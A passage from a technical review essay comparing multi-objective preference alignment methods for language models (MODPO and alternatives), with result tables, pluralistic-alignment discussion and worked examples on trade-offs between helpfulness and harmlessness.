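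The fronts may have fallen because the training sets with more conflicts contained fewer pairs in which one answer was better on both objectives. A model learns from those pairs to improve on both at once. Because the sets were equal in size, the one with 90% conflicts had a tenth as many of these pairs as the one with none. The experiment did not add conflicting pairs to a fixed number of agreeing ones, which would have shown whether conflicts are harmful in themselves.

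Li and colleagues' remedy makes sense on either explanation. For each conflicting pair, they look for a third answer that is better than both originals on both objectives. They train a DPO model for each objective and use a mixture of these models to generate new answers. They then have the models criticise and rewrite the answers, and keep only those that score above both originals on the models' own DPO scores. Finally, they train the models on comparisons between the new answer and each original. This produced 2,102 new answers from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails examples.

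The resulting models had a better front than MODPO and every other method in the comparison. Replacing the conflicting pairs with agreeing ones removed the benefit, which supports the view that the new answers help because they resolve conflicts. The new answers did not always meet the intended standard. Separate reward models rated the new BeaverTails answers much safer than the originals but, on average, slightly less helpful than the answers that annotators had preferred for helpfulness. Li and colleagues did not combine the remedy with MODPO.

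Their main comparison also gives an independent ranking of the older methods, mostly on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. MODPO generally beat DPO soups and loss weighting, as it had in the original experiments. It did worse than decoding-time mixing, which combines the predictions of separately trained DPO models to choose each word.

### Separate output layers and PPO

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence against MODPO. Its method, multi-action-head DPO, gives one language model a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Each comparison trains the head for its objective and the body of the model, which all the heads share. When the model writes, it combines the heads' predictions using weights the user chooses, so the user can change the balance between objectives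 without retraining.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and weighting the objectives equally. The scores below come from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They are averages over three runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
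| Starting model | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| DPO soups | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| MODPO | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| PPO on the summed rewards | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Multi-action-head DPO | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

MODPO did better than the starting model and DPO soups on every objective, and multi-action-head DPO did better than MODPO on every objective. The differences between these methods are small, but on most measures they are larger than the variation between runs.

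PPO, used here as a form of MORLHF, produced the most helpful model, but that model was less honest and less truthful than the starting model. This is surprising because PPO was maximising the sum of all three rewards. MODPO's three scores add up to more than PPO's, so either the reinforcement learning fell well short of its optimum or the way the researchers normalised the rewards gave helpfulness extra influence. In the original safety tests, MODPO was ahead on helpfulness instead. The two methods can reach different balances between objectives at the same weights, and which one favours helpfulness seems to depend on the setup.

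On mathematics problems, MODPO and multi-action-head DPO were about equally accurate, at 73% and 72%, but a language model rated 87% of multi-action-head DPO's solutions as engaging, against 74% of MODPO's. In programming tutorials, MODPO was slightly more accurate (70% against 69%) but much less engaging (36% against 45%). Even ordinary DPO on pooled data matched MODPO's accuracy on these tutorials and reached 45% on engagement. These comparisons used only one set of weights for MODPO, so they show only one of its possible trade-offs between accuracy and engagement on each task. A higher weight on engagement might have closed part of the gap.

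Shen and colleagues also ran a test with 7,500 pairs whose helpfulness and honesty labels always disagreed. The starting model scored the same as in the main comparison, which suggests that these pairs were used for training and that the test questions did not change. With ordinary DPO on the pooled labels, helpfulness fell to 0.34 and honesty to 0.07. MODPO scored 0.61 for helpfulness and 0.34 for honesty, almost the same as in the main comparison. This is evidence against the idea that conflicting labels severely harm MODPO, though the data and objectives differ from those of Li and colleagues. It also supports the original argument for MODPO, that keeping the objectives separate prevents the damage caused by pooling them.

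### An application to psychotherapy

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) used MODPO to train a chatbot that responds to people seeking mental health support. The researchers surveyed 335 people who had recently had a mental health disorder and turned 150 of the responses into personas for GPT-5 to role-play. One hundred personas ranked answers to posts from Reddit mental health forums to produce the training data, and the other 50 judged the trained models on 600 new posts. Most respondents ranked empathy as their top priority, so the researchers trained on empathy comparisons and put safety in the margin, weighting the two equally.

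The table gives each model's average win rate against the six others in the comparison, which included GPT-4o and the untrained starting model.

| Training method | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint-loss DPO | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| DPO soups | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuning on empathetic answers | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Training with MODPO made the model much safer but somewhat less empathetic, in line with the weights given to the two objectives. Joint-loss DPO, which adds the weighted score gaps for both objectives inside a single logistic function, produced a model that was just as safe but less empathetic than MODPO's. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on both objectives, and MODPO's loss accounts for the extra empathy.

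The safety gain shrank when the researchers added four more objectives, including trust and patient autonomy. With two objectives, MODPO had beaten the starting model on safety in 69.8% of direct comparisons and lost in 29.7%. With six, its average safety win rate was 52.3%, against 46.8% for the starting model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to spreading the training signal over more objectives. They also write that building safety into the objective stops a model from pleasing patients at the expense of safety, but a weighted sum cannot guarantee that, because a large enough gain in empathy can outweigh a loss of safety.

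Unlike the original experiments, this study included human judges. Six licensed clinicians compared answers from the six-objective model and the starting model on 100 posts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Most of them preferred the MODPO answer on 64 posts, whereas the GPT-5 personas preferred it on nearly all 100, so the automatic evaluation overestimated the improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another on overall preference only slightly more often than chance. They did not see answers from models trained with DPO soups, joint-loss DPO or any other method, so their judgements are evidence that training with MODPO improved the chatbot, but not that MODPO was the best way to train it.

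### A different algorithm under the same name

Some results published under the name "MODPO" are for a different method. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares its system with a "MODPO" baseline that took 406 GPU hours to train and won 69% of comparisons on one dataset and 34% on another. According to the paper's description of the experiments, this baseline is controllable DPO, an algorithm by Guo and colleagues that writes the desired reward levels into the prompt. The paper uses "MODPO" for both this algorithm and the margin-based method that Zhou and colleagues introduced. The baseline's figures therefore don't measure the training time or quality of Zhou and colleagues' method, and they don't belong in a collection of MODPO results.

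## Can a choice of weights serve people with different values?

MODPO lets people choose between models that weigh the same objectives differently, which helps if they disagree only about the weights. But people also disagree about which objectives matter and what counts as meeting them, and some refuse to trade off certain values against others at all.

### Kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a language model to reflect different values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a chosen perspective, such as a culture or a moral framework. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population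 would.

Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre, and someone asks a chatbot whether the city should do it. An Overton model would set out the case for and against. A steerable model would answer as a cyclist or a shopkeeper might, depending on the user's choice. A distributional model would support the ban in 60% of its replies.

MODPO is a form of steering that uses weights instead of a named perspective. Sorensen and colleagues define steerability for a single model that takes the perspective as an input, whereas with MODPO someone steers by picking one of several models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classes personalisation as steerable pluralism.

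The other two kinds need different training. A MODPO model with equal weights gives one balanced answer and is not trained to list several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to list them. Matching a population is harder still, because alignment training tends to move models away from public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in the United States, using a distance that is zero for a perfect match. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the distance was 0.37 before alignment and 0.53 after. MODPO would probably not reverse this, since each of its models maximises a single combined reward.

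### Who chooses the objectives and the weights?

The developer fixes MODPO's objectives by choosing the datasets. Someone who cares most about political neutrality, or who disagrees with the annotators about what is harmful, can't express that by adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. MODPO avoids the problem of pooling different objectives, but the reward for each objective, such as harmlessness, still pools the annotators' judgements.

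Zhou and colleagues did not look for the best weights for any particular group. A person with a private assistant could try several models. Sorensen and colleagues point out that for a public service, someone must decide which kinds of steering are acceptable. A model with no weight on harmlessness can lie on the Pareto front, but most companies would not want to offer it.

People who share one model also need a way to settle their disagreements. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) considers annotators who share the same rewards but weigh them differently. It proves that training on the annotators' average reward gives the model that is best for their average weights, though that model may suit none of them. In practice, training may not reach even this compromise, because a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons follows the Borda count and not the average reward.

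Sorensen and colleagues suggest estimating a separate reward $u_i$ for each of the $n$ people affected, then combining these rewards with an explicit welfare function. One family of such functions is

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average. As α grows, the people with the lowest rewards count for more, until only the worst-off person matters. The choice can change the answer. Suppose ten people share a chatbot that receives the prompt asking for an official's home address. Nine of them put a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, and the tenth puts 0.9 on harmlessness. With the invented scores used earlier for this prompt, the results are:

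| Answer | Reward for each of the nine | Reward for the tenth | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private address | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.28 | 0.4 |
| Office address | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 0.4 |

The private address has the highest average reward, while the worst-off person does best with the office address. At $\alpha = 1$, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the office address already scores higher, at 3.00 to 2.89. MODPO could train a model to favour either answer, but the group must first agree on a rule. These rules also assume that a reward of 3 means the same for one person as for another.

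### Can weighted sums reach every trade-off?

A common objection to weighted sums is that they miss parts of the Pareto front. Suppose the office address scored only 1.5 on each objective, while the private address still scored 4 and 0 and the refusal 0 and 4. None of the three answers beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the front. But the office address never has the highest weighted sum. It scores 1.5 at any weights, while the other two both score 2 at equal weights and one of them scores more than 2 at any other weights. The front bends inwards at the office address, and a weighted sum can only select points where the front bulges outwards or is flat.

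The objection fails if a model may randomise and is judged by its average rewards. A model that gives the private address half the time and refuses the other half averages 2 on each objective, which is better than the office address on both. If such mixtures count as options, the office address is no longer on the Pareto front.

Zhong and colleagues use this idea to prove that weighted sums can recover the whole Pareto front. Given any two models, a third can follow the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise, so its average rewards lie on the straight line between theirs. The set of attainable average rewards therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. By a standard theorem about convex sets, every point on the front maximises some weighted sum. The argument still holds with the KL penalty, because the penalty for a mixture is never more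 than the average of the penalties for its parts. The proof assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the optimum for every set of weights.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that methods that combine rewards into one, including MODPO, cannot recover the whole Pareto front, and it illustrates this with two toy problems in which the answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. In one, the rewards for a prompt $x$ are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. When $x = 0$, the answer $y = 0.5$ gives rewards of 0.25 and −0.41. No weighted sum selects it, but choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives average rewards of 0.50 and −0.35, which are both higher. In the other problem, weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal answer even without randomising, so neither problem is a counterexample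 to the proof by Zhong and colleagues.

MODPO's optimal models randomise their answers anyway. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and β is 1, the best model for equal weights gives the private address 38% of the time, refuses 38% of the time and gives the office address 23% of the time. This model's average rewards are good, but a user might reasonably prefer an assistant that always gives the office address to one that sometimes reveals where an official lives, in which case a weighted sum of these scores is the wrong measure for that user.

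### Limits that people will not trade

Some people would say that a chatbot must never reveal a private address, however helpful doing so would be. They reject any trade-off between privacy and helpfulness, so convexity does not resolve their objection. Sorensen and colleagues note that many philosophers regard some values as incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be traded off on a common scale. They also note that most of machine learning is incompatible with this view. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) treats incommensurability as the starting point for pluralistic alignment.

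Raising the weight on harmlessness makes a disclosure rarer but doesn't rule it out. With the original scores and the same assumptions about β and the reference model, the best model for a harmlessness weight of 0.9 still gives the private address 2.6% of the time. As long as the rewards are finite, the best model gives some probability to every answer the reference model might give. A developer who wants a strict limit has to enforce it separately, for example by blocking replies that contain home addresses.

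*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* offers a partial solution by setting minimum levels for secondary objectives. Its method, MOPO, measures each objective by how often an answer would beat an alternative, so a minimum might require winning 70% of safety comparisons. That is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.4 on safety, which few people could explain.

The solution is still a weighted sum. For one primary and one secondary objective, the best model has the form

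$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p_1(y) + \lambda\, p_2(y)}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the answer's chances of winning on the two objectives and τ plays the role of β. The weight λ rises when the secondary objective falls below its minimum and drops when there is room to spare. The minimum applies to the average over many prompts, so a model can meet it and still give some terrible answers. In practice, the algorithm also sets the minimums itself, by repeatedly resetting them to a fraction of the level that a recent version of the model reached. This avoids a search for workable values but takes the choice away from the user.

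MOPO is one of the few newer methods that researchers have compared directly with MODPO. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, while MODPO scored 0.35 and 0.33. MOPO also did better with three objectives. Part of this lead may come from weaker regularisation. MODPO's reference model stays fixed, but MOPO periodically replaces its own with a recent version of the model in training, so it can move further from the starting point.

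### Do people's preferences fit weighted sums?

Even people who accept trade-offs may not make them at a constant rate. In their analysis of annotators, Zhong and colleagues assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared rewards, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They don't test this assumption. To test it directly, researchers could ask the same people to judge answers on each objective and overall, estimate each person's weights from some prompts, and check whether those weights predict their overall choices on other prompts.

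Suitable weights may vary with the prompt, since a person may want caution in medical advice but not in a joke. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict weights from the prompt alone. To create the training targets, they scored each preferred answer in an ordinary preference dataset with several reward models and converted the scores into weights that sum to one, with higher scores giving larger weights.

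They then compared MORLHF using the predicted weights with MORLHF using fixed, equal weights. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate against a GPT-4 model rose from 44.2% with equal weights to 63.5% with predicted weights. This suggests that one fixed set of weights fits varied prompts poorly, although the comparison did not include the best fixed weights. It also measured general quality, not how well the weights matched any individual's values.

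Users don't have to choose weights, but two people who send the same prompt get the same default weights, whatever their values. A high score on an objective is also a poor measure of its importance, because the preferred answer to a harmless question will score well on harmlessness even if the person who chose it never thought about safety. A version of the method that takes weights as an input lets users override the default.

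Liu and colleagues did not test their method against MODPO, but the two could be combined. The derivation of MODPO's loss treats each prompt separately, so its weights could vary from prompt to prompt.

### One model per objective

MODPO's other main limit is that a person whose preferred balance falls between two trained models has to accept one of them or wait for another training run. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid this by training one model per objective and mixing the models' predictions when generating text.

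By the formula behind DPO, the best model $\pi_i$ for reward $r_i$ alone is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r_i/\beta)$. Raising each model's probability for an answer to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The reference model appears only once on the right because the weights sum to one. After rescaling, the right-hand side is the best model for the weighted reward, the same model that MODPO and MORLHF target. As in DPO, nobody can compute the rescaling factor, so Shi and colleagues apply the rule to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time choosing the token with the highest product.

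This shortcut is only approximate. Suppose two equally weighted models each begin an answer with A or B with probability 0.5. After A, both always write the same ending. After B, there are two possible endings, and one model writes the first 90% of the time while the other writes the second 90% of the time. Taking the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for each whole answer gives 0.5 for the answer beginning with A and 0.15 for each answer beginning with B, so the best combined model starts with A 62.5% of the time. The shortcut starts with A only 50% of the time, because it combines the models one token at a time and ignores their disagreement after B.

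Shi and colleagues' method lets users choose any weights without further training, but every model has to run for every token, and the models must share a vocabulary. On BeaverTails, Shi and colleagues found that their method did slightly worse than MODPO, whereas Li and colleagues later found the reverse.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

A single model can also learn to follow weights written in its prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) train such a model with a method called MO-ODPO, described in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. At each training step, they draw random weights, add them to the prompt and have the model write two answers. Reward models score both answers on every objective, and the answer with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update.

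MO-ODPO produces one model for all weights, with no extra computation when people use it. But training requires a reward model for every objective and constantly generates new text, which MODPO avoids. The labels record which answer scored higher but not by how much, so MODPO's guarantee of matching the MORLHF optimum doesn't carry over. In tests on dialogue and summarisation, MO-ODPO had a better front than every baseline except a form of DPO soups, which reached higher scores on individual objectives. Gupta and colleagues discuss MODPO but did not test it.

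The results depend on which weights the model is trained on. If too few of them are near the extremes, for instance, the model may never learn to give one objective nearly all the weight. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) addresses this with MAESTRO, which trains a single model with PPO and keeps shifting the random sampling of weights towards those on which the model currently performs worst. This helps people with unusual weights, but not people whose values are missing from the list of objectives.

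Lee and colleagues give an example of how the weights change a model's answer when it is asked which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists several animals. With equal weights, it also advises checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

On BeaverTails, training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, while eleven MORLHF runs at different weights took 101.94. MAESTRO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's, and it still outperformed the other methods when new reward models scored the same answers. The five baselines did not include MODPO or MO-ODPO. If MODPO reduced GPU hours relative to MORLHF by the same proportion as in its original safety experiments, training eleven models would take about 30 GPU hours. MODPO would then use fewer GPU hours than MAESTRO only if a developer needed no more than about three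 models.

Weights in a prompt are also easier to change than a choice of model. If users can edit that part of the prompt, they can set the weight on harmlessness to zero, so a company that wants to limit the range of weights has to control the prompt text. With MODPO, the company can limit the range by not releasing models trained with the weights it wants to exclude.
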